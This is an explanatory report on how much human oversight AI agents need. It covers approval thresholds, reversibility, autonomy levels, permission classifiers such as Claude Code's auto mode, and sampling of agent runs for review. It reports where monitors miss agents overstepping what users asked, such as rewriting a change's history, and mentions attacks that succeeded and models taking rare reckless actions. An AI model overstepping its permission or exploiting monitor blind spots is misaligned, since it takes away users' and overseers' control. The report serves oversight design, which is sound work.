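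Asking for a person's attention more often can therefore reduce its value. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't lead to safe behavior. Each check in this section's formulas is 15 minutes of real reading, so the formulas don't apply to one-second clicks.

### How many agents one person can supervise

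Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can manage with a number called fan-out:

fan-out = (time a machine can run unattended) / (time each interaction takes) + 1

The person handles the other machines while the first one runs, and the extra 1 counts the machine getting attention. For the agent that works four times as fast as a person, an hour of running and a 15-minute check give a fan-out of about five. Under the 1 percent rule, the agent could run for only 2.6 minutes between checks, so its supervisor couldn't manage a second agent, and the first would spend most of its time waiting.

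The number of agents one person can supervise, called fan-out, grows slowly as agents improve. When the person checks at the best interval, the number of agents running unattended is √(M/C), where M is how long an agent runs before failing and C is how long a check takes. An agent that runs ten times as long before failing therefore lets one person supervise only about three times as many. Cutting the time for a check to a tenth has the same effect. Faster agents need attention more often, so one person can supervise fewer of them, even though they get more work done in total.

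Driverless taxis are a working example of one person helping many machines. A car requests help, for instance in getting past a blocked lane, and a remote assistant usually suggests what to do rather than driving the car. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, said that staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. By the fan-out formula, one assistant could handle 25 to 50 cars. Cruise had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

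It needed spare capacity because requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they come at random and an assistant is busy 80 percent of the time, a car waits on average about four times as long as a typical request takes. Someone with five agents, each needing 15 minutes of every 75, would have no spare time. With three agents, they would be busy about 60 percent of the time.

An agent can usually wait without harm, whereas a stopped self-driving car may block traffic. But remote assistance works because the car asks for help, and an agent doesn't ask about a failure it hasn't detected. Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Those questions don't replace checks, since even the best agents in Princeton's reliability tests were poor at telling their failed runs from their successful ones.

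### Reviewing twice as much work

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, show what happened to checking at a company that set out to double its output. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code, which another developer normally reviews before it takes effect. The company put no limit on what staff could spend on AI tools. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026:

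| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

By the end, the company attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI. He and colleagues estimate that using AI tools made individual developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. They could not tell how much of the rest of the doubling came from AI, because it affected everyone at once.

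The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with no human review at all grew about ninefold.

Good work may need no comment, so an approval without one doesn't prove the review was careless. But reviewers did not become twice as fast at careful reading. After the mandate, pull requests attributed to AI took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to completion than comparable ones by the same developers. He and colleagues cite earlier warnings from automation research that people rely too much on machines when they can't keep up with them.

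In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reading. Interviews suggested that the growing number of pull requests was one reason. AI help makes each check less work, but a reviewer who relies on an AI summary may miss whatever the summary leaves out.

People who run many agents at once get their work reviewed least often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. About 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by someone other than their author. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, though this difference disappeared after weighting by contributor. For people running fleets of agents, the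 rate was below 30 percent. This group's rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can account for only part of the gap.

Checking has become a bottleneck in science too. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify AI's output.

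At the company that doubled its output, less review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier reviewing had found little, or automated reviewers caught many of the same errors.

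But developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, so this measure misses silent failures. He and colleagues warn that it also misses defects that appear later and code that becomes harder to maintain. They recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. To estimate how many failures the unreviewed changes contain, the company would need people to read a random sample of them carefully.

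## How much should an agent do without approval?

A person should approve an agent's action in advance if, on average, the review prevents more loss than it costs. Suppose the action fails with probability f, and each failure costs L. A review costs c and catches a share d of failures. Approval is then worthwhile when:

f × d × L > c

Take a $20 review that catches 80 percent of failures. If a failure costs $500, approval is worthwhile when the agent is less than 95 percent reliable at that action. If a failure costs $50,000, the threshold is 99.95 percent. The dollar amounts, here and below, are illustrative:

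| Cost of a failure | Approval is worthwhile below |
|---|---|
| $25 or less | never |
| $100 | 75% reliability |
| $500 | 95% |
| $5,000 | 99.5% |
| $50,000 | 99.95% |
| $1 million | 99.9975% |

The rule comes from the cost-loss model, which meteorologists use to decide when a forecast justifies paying for protection against bad weather. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same model to deciding which answers to review before release.

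The rule assumes that a review never makes things worse, but *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) assumes that a fixed share of items is wrong after review, regardless of how many were wrong before. If that share is 1 percent, a $20 review of a $50,000 item saves money only if the agent is less than 98.96 percent reliable, so an agent that is right 99.5 percent of the time does better without the reviewer. The paper's assumption fits work in which reviewers retype figures and can introduce errors, whereas reviewers who can only accept or refuse an action introduce few.

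An action may not be worth delegating even when reviewing it is worthwhile. Suppose an agent succeeds at an action 99 percent of the time and each failure costs $50,000. Without review, the average loss is $500 per action. A $20 review reduces that loss to $100, from the failures it misses, for a total cost of $120. If delegating the action saves the company less than that, the agent shouldn't take it at all.

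### Why approval depends on the action

An agent may be 97 percent reliable both at editing a web page, where a mistake costs $500, and at making payments, where a mistake costs $50,000. Under the rule, it should edit the page without approval but ask before each payment, so a single level of autonomy would be wrong for one of the two tasks.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Judged by its actions alone, an agent that works entirely by itself but can only read data is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, though access to sensitive data can raise the read-only agent's risk considerably. Approval also doesn't make the transfer easier to recall. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that whether an action can be undone depends on the tool and the cost of reversal,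 not on who authorized the action.

The failure rate in the rule is also specific to one kind of action, and it can differ greatly from the agent's failure rate on whole tasks. An agent that completes 80 percent of its tasks may fail mostly by giving up or writing poor code, and pay the wrong account only once in 10,000 tasks. The decision to require approval for its payments should therefore use the wrong-payment rate, not the task success rate.

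*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists other properties of an action that should limit how far a company automates it. They include the harm a mistake would do, the time available to decide, whether anything independent of the agent can verify the action, and whether an attacker could influence it. The paper gives most weight to whether someone can undo the action, because "reversibility converts an error into a cost".

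Errors can also spread when an agent builds on its own unreviewed work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this to the calculation by making the harm per action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If the harm per action before any spread is a third of the cost of a review, the simple rule is to review nothing. With the spread the work assumes, total cost is lowest when about a fifth of actions are reviewed. That share depends entirely on the assumption, but reviewing some low-stakes actions can be worthwhile if later, higher-stakes ones rely on them.

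### Undo, spending limits and restricted access

A company can lower the reliability it needs by making failures cheaper. One way is to make mistakes reversible, though this helps much less when mistakes are hard to notice. Suppose a mistake costs $50,000 if it stands but only $100 if someone undoes it in time. If people notice 95 percent of mistakes in time, the average loss per mistake falls to about $2,600, and the approval threshold falls from 99.95 to 99 percent reliability. If they notice 99.9 percent in time, the threshold falls to 83 percent.

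Fully undoing an action is also harder than it sounds. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have a full record of that state, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the last condition because people who read it still know what it said.

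In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased what a colleague had written since. Deleting a database table that an agent had created destroyed a row that someone else had added. Merging both versions of a file kept everyone's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

They also sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. About 62 percent fell into the safest class, mostly tools that only read data, and 21.5 percent into the least reversible one. By contrast, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The figures are compatible, because an agent may read hundreds of files before it sends one email. Both depend on uncertain labels. A Claude model produced Anthropic's, and when one of the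 tool study's authors reviewed 148 of its labels with AI help, he or she agreed with only half and moved most of the others to a less reversible class.

Finer classes may not reduce the number of approvals. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their system to 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack, it would have produced 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. A simple rule requiring approval before every change would have produced 1,895. In 29 other runs, an attacker had succeeded. Their system would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29, and the simple rule in 18. The 11-run difference came entirely from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data.

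Spending limits are simpler. A $500 cap on each payment lowers the threshold in the example from 99.95 to 95 percent, provided total spending is also capped. Without a total cap, an agent stuck in a loop could make a hundred wrong payments of $500 before anyone noticed.

Restricted access can rule out a failure. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete it, however unreliable the agent is. Software has to enforce the restriction, since an instruction not to delete anything only makes deletion less likely.

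Limits like these also reduce the amount of evidence needed. Under the zero-failure rule, showing 99.95 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence takes about 6,000 independent runs without a failure, while showing 95 percent reliability takes 59. A company that wants an agent to act without approval will usually find it easier to cut the cost of a failure from $50,000 to $500 than to prove that the agent is reliable enough to risk the larger loss.

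### Safety integrity levels

Engineers already have a standard, IEC 61508, that matches permitted failure rates to risk. It covers electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts a valve when pressure in a chemical tank gets too high. Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without the system and decide how often they could tolerate one. The ratio is the risk reduction the system must achieve.

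For example, suppose a tank would burst once every ten years without protection, and the tolerable rate is once every 50,000 years. The protection system must cut the rate 5,000-fold, so it may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it's needed. The standard groups such targets into four safety integrity levels. For systems that rarely have to act, level 1 requires fewer than one failure in every 10 times they're needed, and each further level cuts the limit tenfold, to one in 10,000 at level 4. The tank's system falls into level 3. Higher levels also require more rigorous development.

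An approval step is also a safety system, but a weak one by this measure. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of failures misses one in five, which is too many even for level 1.

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, write similar guidance for agents, with reliability requirements matched to the setting in which a company uses an agent. The idea of setting stricter requirements where failure has worse consequences applies well to agents, but the calculation doesn't transfer well because it requires facts that are rarely available for them.

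A shutdown valve has one job in one plant, so engineers can estimate how often the pressure will rise, but an agent may get a task that nobody foresaw when testing it. The valve also stays the same for years while records of its failures accumulate, whereas a vendor may replace an agent's model within months. Engineers can estimate the worst explosion from the size and contents of the tank, but there is no comparable upper limit on the harm from an agent with a command line and a company's passwords.

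The standard's approach fits the controls around an agent better than the agent itself. A payment cap or a program that blocks deletions has a fixed function, stays the same when the model changes, and limits the possible harm.

### Levels of autonomy

Scales of automation go back at least to the engineers Sheridan and Verplank, who proposed ten levels for controlling undersea vehicles from a distance. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this history through the levels now used for self-driving cars, and adopts a newer scale for agents. The newer scale comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define each level by the user's role:

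| Level | User's role | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, while the user plans and decides |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and the user can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or before consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

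Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has separately from what it is able to do. A very capable agent can still ask before every step, while an agent that can use only a calculator can safely run all day without supervision. They propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment.

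One proposed way to find an agent's autonomy level is to run it without help, then gradually add human involvement until it reaches a target success rate. The result depends heavily on the target. An agent might reach 50 percent alone, 80 percent with an approver and 99 percent only with a collaborator, so the same agent on the same tasks would be at level 5, 4 or 2 depending on which target was used. A certificate of the agent's level would mean little unless it also gave the target success rate.

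Level 4 comes closest to the approval rule because the user can choose in advance which actions need approval. But Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not recognize which actions are consequential, and that users who lose interest may approve whatever it proposes.

### Profiles for banks

Hsu and colleagues propose a more detailed scheme for financial services in a working draft dated September 2026. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, sponsors the work. In April, the US banking agencies left agents out of their guidance on managing model risk, so banks have no common way to describe what their agents may do.

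A profile covers one agent as a particular bank uses it, and specifies how independently the agent works, what kind of work it does, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls surround it. The draft has twelve classes of action, ordered roughly by how hard they are to undo, from reading records, through contacting customers and moving money, to creating other agents. In one example, a coding agent may read code, run tests and open a pull request, but it may not merge the change, deploy it or read secret keys. A person approves each merge.

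Each profile also has minimum results, called floors, and an agent that misses one gets no profile, however good its average. The coding agent must attempt no catastrophic action during testing, leave no tool in an unrecoverable state, and recognize at least a set share of requests outside its domain. An agent that sorts alerts about suspicious transactions must never invent facts in a draft report, try to contact a customer, or try to file a report itself.

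These floors account for severity, which an average success rate does not measure. But the strictness of a floor of zero bad actions depends on the number of test runs, which Hsu and colleagues leave open. An agent that attempts a forbidden action in 1 percent of its runs would have a 61 percent chance of completing 50 independent runs without attempting one. The profiles in their examples also expire after a month, or sooner if the model changes materially, so a bank that wanted to show 99 percent reliability would have to repeat all 299 runs every month for each agent.

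The draft's treatment of approvals may be its best idea. A bank can't claim that people approve an agent's important actions just because the software prompts them to. If the logs show that reviewers accept almost everything by reflex, the profile puts the agent in a more autonomous tier. Testers can also plant harmless but wrong proposals and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Oversight duties in the European Union

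Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and must remain aware that they may rely on it too much. The article sets no maximum failure rate, and Hsu and colleagues point out that the Act does not define levels of autonomy.

These duties do not yet apply. An amendment published in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. These systems include AI used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same date for the part of the Act that contains Article 14. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is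 August 2, 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

These rules would normally cover an agent that decides on loan applications but not one that writes ordinary business software. A company using both would therefore be legally required to oversee the loan agent but could decide for itself how much to oversee the coding agent, even if a mistake by the coding agent could cost more.

### Replacing approval prompts with a classifier

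Claude Code originally asked users to approve every command and file change. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced an alternative in which a model makes most of these decisions. In August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that can read data and edit files inside the project without approval. For most other actions, a classifier, a separate language model, decides whether to allow or block them. It first makes a quick decision, and reasons at length only if that decision is to block. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't affect its decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the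 system brings in a person.

Anthropic reported these error rates for the version it launched:

| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |

The 17 percent is the most relevant figure for everyday mistakes, but it comes from nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the change's history.

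The case for auto mode rests on how people handle permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of them. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of requests if one in a hundred were bad.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once per session, replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with older research on attention.

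The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But the difference is so large that ordinary users would have to be several times more careful than the testers to match the classifier. Many users don't review commands at all, and Anthropic reports that 62 percent have at some point turned off all permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands.

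Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

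Permission classifiers do much worse when the request doesn't say what the agent may access or change. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) found that the classifiers in three coding products approved 54 to 93 percent of out-of-scope actions after deliberately vague requests. When the request stated a rule it had previously left out, they approved 8 to 26 percent of the actions that broke that rule.

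Other companies have made the same change. The code editor Cursor uses a classifier that blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 percent of conversations have at least one interruption.

A classifier costs very little per action, so by the approval rule it's worth using almost everywhere. The harder decision is whether a person should review the action as well. Suppose the classifier stops 83 percent of the failures that would cost $50,000, and a $20 human review catches 80 percent of the rest. The human review is then worth its cost only if the agent is less than 99.7 percent reliable, compared with 99.95 percent without the classifier. If people tend to miss the same failures as the classifier, the threshold is even lower because their review catches fewer of the remaining failures. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

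### Arguments for wider autonomy

Unnecessary approval requests make people less careful with the necessary ones. Claude Code's users reject only 3 percent of requests to take a single action, but 39 percent of the plans it presents. This suggests that people give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones, although they may simply disagree with plans more often. Dropping prompts for harmless actions could therefore improve how people review the remaining requests.

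*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar split, with automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human reviewers for high-impact, irreversible ones. It also recommends limiting how many requests each reviewer handles. If requests exceed the limit, the company should slow or pause some agents, or add reviewers.

The rule should also include the cost of waiting for approval. If an agent's work stops until someone answers and the delay costs $100, a $20 review costs $120 in total. For a $500 failure, approval is then worth the expense only when reliability is below 70 percent, instead of 95. Some actions can't wait for approval. A bank has milliseconds to accept or decline a card payment, so it must either let software decide within fixed limits or not automate the decision.

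People also make mistakes, so the fair comparison is with the person who would otherwise do the work or approve it. Feng and colleagues note that human involvement can make the result worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow. Requiring 99.95 percent reliability from an agent makes little sense if the employee it replaces achieves 99 percent under the same controls, unless the agent's failures would be worse or harder to notice.

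### Failures that success rates hide

The strongest reason for caution is that the most expensive failures may be too rare to appear in any test. Suppose one action in 10,000 destroys data worth $1 million, and the agent never fails otherwise. Its success rate is 99.99 percent, and a test of 299 runs would show no failures 97 percent of the time. The average loss is still $100 per action. A $20 review that catches 80 percent of failures would prevent an average of $80 in losses per action, but a team that knew only the test result would probably drop it.

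Even a correct average can mislead. A company that couldn't survive a $1 million loss should pay more to avoid it than the average suggests, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. Agents can also fail together. Hsu and colleagues warn that a fault in a shared platform, such as passwords that give too much access, appears in every agent built on it. The risks from those agents therefore shouldn't be treated as small and independent.

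A company also can't easily learn from experience how severe failures can be, because a clean record contains no severe failures to measure. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had taken rare but serious and reckless actions that it had not anticipated from its pre-release tests. Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same behavior, but a company that judged the severity of failures from those cases would probably have underestimated it.

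These objections apply mainly to actions with no clear limit on the harm. For a capped payment or a reversible edit, the worst case is known and small, so a company can safely let the agent act and learn from its mistakes. For an agent with broad access to live systems, nobody can give a reliable figure for L, so the approval rule can't justify dropping human review. A company can narrow the access until it can estimate the worst case, or keep a careful reviewer and accept the delay.

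## Which runs should be reviewed?

After runs have ended, people should review most of those that a monitor flagged as suspicious, plus a small random sample of the rest. The flagged runs contain most of the failures the monitor can recognize, and reviewers can use the random sample to estimate how many failures the monitor misses.

A team needs to review randomly chosen runs to learn how often its agent fails, because any other choice makes failures look more or less common than they are. If the goal is to find and repair failures, the team should review the runs where failures are most likely.

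A hypothetical agent makes 100,000 runs a day and fails in 100 of them, or 0.1 percent. If people review a random 1 percent of runs, they read 1,000 records a day and find one failure on average. On 37 percent of days they find none.

Suppose a monitor reads every run and flags 90 percent of failures and 1 percent of good runs. It flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good runs, so people have 1,089 runs to review. That is only slightly more than the random sample, but it includes 90 failures instead of one.

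Only 8 percent of the flagged runs are failures, even though the monitor correctly passes 99 percent of good runs. Good runs outnumber failures 999 to 1, so a small share of them is still a large number. The rarer failures become, the more of the reviewers' time goes on good runs:

| Agent's failure rate | Runs flagged per day | Share of flagged runs that are failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,890 | 48% |
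| 0.1% | 1,089 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1,009 | 0.9% |

A team with too much to review gains most by reducing false alarms. If the monitor flagged 0.1 percent of good runs instead of 1 percent, reviewers would have 190 runs a day to read, and 47 percent of them would be failures. Raising the share of failures the monitor catches from 90 to 95 percent would find five more failures a day but leave the number of runs to read almost unchanged.

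The monitor in this example is good, but not implausibly good. Anthropic's permission classifier for Claude Code blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions and caught 83 percent of a small set of actions that went too far. At those rates, a monitor would flag 483 runs a day, and 17 percent of them would be failures. However, the classifier judges single actions, and a subtle error in finished work may be much harder to spot.

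### Runs that the monitor does not flag

If reviewers find 90 failures among the flagged runs, the monitor may have caught 90 percent of 100 failures or 10 percent of 900. The flagged runs could look the same in both cases, so somebody has to review runs that the monitor passed to tell which is true.

In the example, the 98,911 unflagged runs contain ten failures, about one in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 a day would include one roughly every ten days. After 30 days of average luck, the team would have these results:

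| | Runs | Reviewed | Failures found | Each failure counts as | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32,670 | 32,670 | 2,700 | 1 | 2,700 |
| Unflagged | 2,967,330 | 30,000 | 3 | 98.9 | 297 |
| Total | 3,000,000 | 62,670 | 2,703 | | 2,997 |

Reviewers read one in 98.9 of the unflagged runs, so each failure they find there stands for 98.9 failures. The weighted total is 2,997 failures in three million runs, or about 0.1 percent, which matches the true rate. Without the weights, the team would divide 2,703 failures by 62,670 reviews and get 4.3 percent, about 43 times the true rate.

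Readers can make the same mistake with published figures. Anthropic found a severe harmful action in 6.3 percent of a set of Claude Code sessions, all of which its safety systems had already flagged. The share among all sessions could be far lower.

Three failures are too few to estimate precisely what share of failures the monitor catches. A count of three is plausible if the true average is anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the monitor may have missed between about 60 and 870 failures in the month, and may catch anywhere from 76 to 98 percent. The estimate of the overall failure rate is much more precise, because reviewers count the failures in flagged runs directly and only the small share in unflagged runs is uncertain. The estimate's standard error is about 6 percent of the rate, compared with 13 percent if the team had used all 62,670 reviews on a random sample.

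More generally, each failure counts as one divided by the run's chance of selection. If reviewers have time for only half of the flagged runs and choose them at random, each failure they find among those runs counts twice. Every run needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a kind of run that nobody reviews.

When review time is short, a team has to trade the precision of its estimate against the number of failures it finds. With 1,000 reviews a day, a team that wanted only the most precise estimate would review about 230 flagged runs and 770 unflagged ones, according to a standard formula from survey statistics, and would find about 19 failures. If it reviewed only flagged runs, it would find about 83 but learn nothing about the failures the monitor misses.

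Reviewers' mistakes can badly distort the estimate. Suppose they wrongly call one good run in 1,000 a failure. Among 30,000 unflagged runs, they would report about 30 false failures along with the three real ones, and the estimated failure rate would double. A second person should therefore reread every reported failure in the random sample, which here means only 33 runs a month.

Failures that reviewers overlook are harder to find. Factories have a procedure for finding them, which the standards organization ASTM calls "checking inspection" in its standard on continuous sampling. The supplier reinspects a sample of the products that a screening crew has already inspected in full, to find out how well the crew is working. A team could likewise give a second reviewer some of the runs that the first one passed.

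All of this arithmetic assumes that an agent's failures do not depend on whether anyone will review the run.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Manufacturers inspected samples of their output long before AI agents existed. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military first used the method to test bullets during the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so the military could not test them all, but without any testing, faulty ammunition could have reached the battlefield. The statistician Harold Dodge proposed testing a random sample from each batch and using the results to decide what to do with the whole batch.

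A plan of this kind has two numbers, as the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains: how many items to inspect, and how many defects to allow before rejecting the batch. Suppose an agent converts 20,000 customer records overnight, each in its own run, and the company holds the results until morning. Somebody reviews 100 of them and accepts the batch if no more than one is wrong. The chance of acceptance depends on how many records in the batch are wrong:

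| Share of records that are wrong | Chance of accepting the batch |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 5% | 4% |

The plan nearly always stops a batch with a 5 percent error rate, but it gives little assurance that the error rate is below 1 percent. That assurance would require 299 reviews without a failure. When a batch fails, people can review all of it and correct the errors, so the released work is better on average than what the agent produced.

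Batch sampling suits work that can wait, such as overnight data conversion, but not a customer-service agent's replies, which go out one at a time and so can't be held back as a batch.

### Dodge's continuous plan

In 1943 Dodge published a plan for goods that come off a production line without a break. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes the plan and its many descendants. With runs in place of manufactured items, it works like this:

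1. Review every run until a set number, i, have passed in a row.
2. Then review only a fraction, f, of runs.
3. As soon as a reviewed run fails, return to reviewing every run.

Reviewers have to classify each run as a pass or a failure, as *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) requires factory inspectors to classify each unit as defective or not. For the second step, reviewers can pick runs at random or take every tenth one. Random selection is safer for agents, because every tenth run might be the same scheduled job.

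Say the team sets i at 100 and f at 10 percent, and the agent fails in 1 percent of runs. It takes 173 runs on average to get 100 passes in a row. Sampling then lasts for 1,000 runs on average, since the agent fails once in 100 runs and reviewers see one failure in ten. They read 100 of those 1,000 runs, so over the whole cycle they review 273 of 1,173 runs, or 23 percent. For a failure rate p, the share of runs reviewed is:

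f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

The more often the agent fails, the more of its work people review. If they correct every failure they find, the plan gives these results:

| Agent's failure rate | Runs reviewed | Runs left with an uncorrected failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.42% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 3% | 70% | 0.90% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

The last column peaks at about 1.1 percent. Over the long term, at most about 1.1 percent of runs end with an uncorrected failure, however unreliable the agent is, provided its failure rate stays constant and reviewers miss nothing. Dodge called this the average outgoing quality limit. The plan's main advantage is that a team can use this limit without knowing the agent's failure rate in advance.

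Guaranteeing the ceiling requires many reviews when failures must be very rare. To guarantee a 0.1 percent ceiling while sampling only 1 percent of runs, the team would need about 2,600 passes in a row before it could start sampling. If the agent failed in 0.1 percent of runs, the team would repeatedly return to full review and read 12 percent of all runs. For the agent that makes 100,000 runs a day, that is about 12,000 reviews, far more than the 1,089 the monitor requires.

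Volume is another problem. An agent that makes 100,000 runs a day completes 100 of them in under a minute and a half. If each review takes 15 minutes, one person needs 25 hours to review those 100. In that time the agent completes more than 100,000 others, which wait or go out unreviewed. Full review therefore requires slowing the agent down or giving it only a small part of the work at first.

According to Hryniewicz, the plan's main weakness is that a single failure brings back full inspection, so staff must often change their routine. In a later version by Dodge and a colleague, inspectors return to full inspection only if another defect turns up soon after the first. This avoids overreacting to isolated defects but delays the response to a real drop in quality, so another version has inspectors check the next four items after any defect.

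Two other variants seem especially useful for agents. In one, inspectors who find a defective item in a sample go back and examine the whole segment of the line it came from. An agent that misreads one invoice from a supplier has probably misread the others too, so reviewers should look at similar runs whenever they find a failure.

The other variant, which Yuri Belyaev proposed in 1975, makes it harder to leave full review. Each failure adds i more runs to the number that must still pass. If an agent fails more often than once in i runs, this number grows faster than the agent can reduce it, and the agent eventually stays under full review for good. With i at 100, this happens to any agent less than 99 percent reliable.

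### After a model update

Dodge's ceiling holds only if the failure rate is constant. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a ceiling when the rate can change, but a higher one. For the plan above, the ceiling rises from 1.1 percent to 8.2 percent, using the formula that Hryniewicz gives.

Few real processes would approach that worst-case figure. Frederick Hillier studied a more ordinary problem in 1964, in which a process runs at an acceptable level and then suddenly gets much worse. A model update could have this effect on an agent.

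When reviewers sample a fraction f of runs, each failure has a chance f of being read. After a sudden change, they therefore miss an average of (1 − f)/f failures before catching the first one, which is nine failures with 10 percent sampling and 99 with 1 percent. A higher failure rate makes these failures happen sooner but doesn't change their average number.

Restarting the plan at the moment of the update avoids most of this. Suppose an update raises an agent's failure rate from 0.5 to 5 percent:

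| | Keep sampling 10% of runs | Return to full review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs until a 95% chance of catching a failure | 598 | 59 |
| Average number of failures missed before the first catch | 9 | 0 |

Under full review, the worse version has less than a 1 percent chance of passing its first 100 runs in a row, and it would need more than 3,000 runs on average to return to sampling. If the update did no harm and the failure rate is still 0.5 percent, returning to sampling takes about 130 reviews on average, compared with 13 if sampling had continued over the same runs. The roughly 117 extra reviews are a modest burden for an agent that makes thousands of runs, but a heavy one if the vendor updates its model every week.

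Other changes can matter as much as a new model. In their scheme for banks, Hsu and colleagues also list new tools, wider access and weaker controls among the changes that can void earlier evidence or narrow what it covers. They want the scheme to separate these from changes that require only some retesting and changes that have no effect. A team could similarly restart the whole plan after a model update but, after adding a tool, restart it only for the runs that use that tool.

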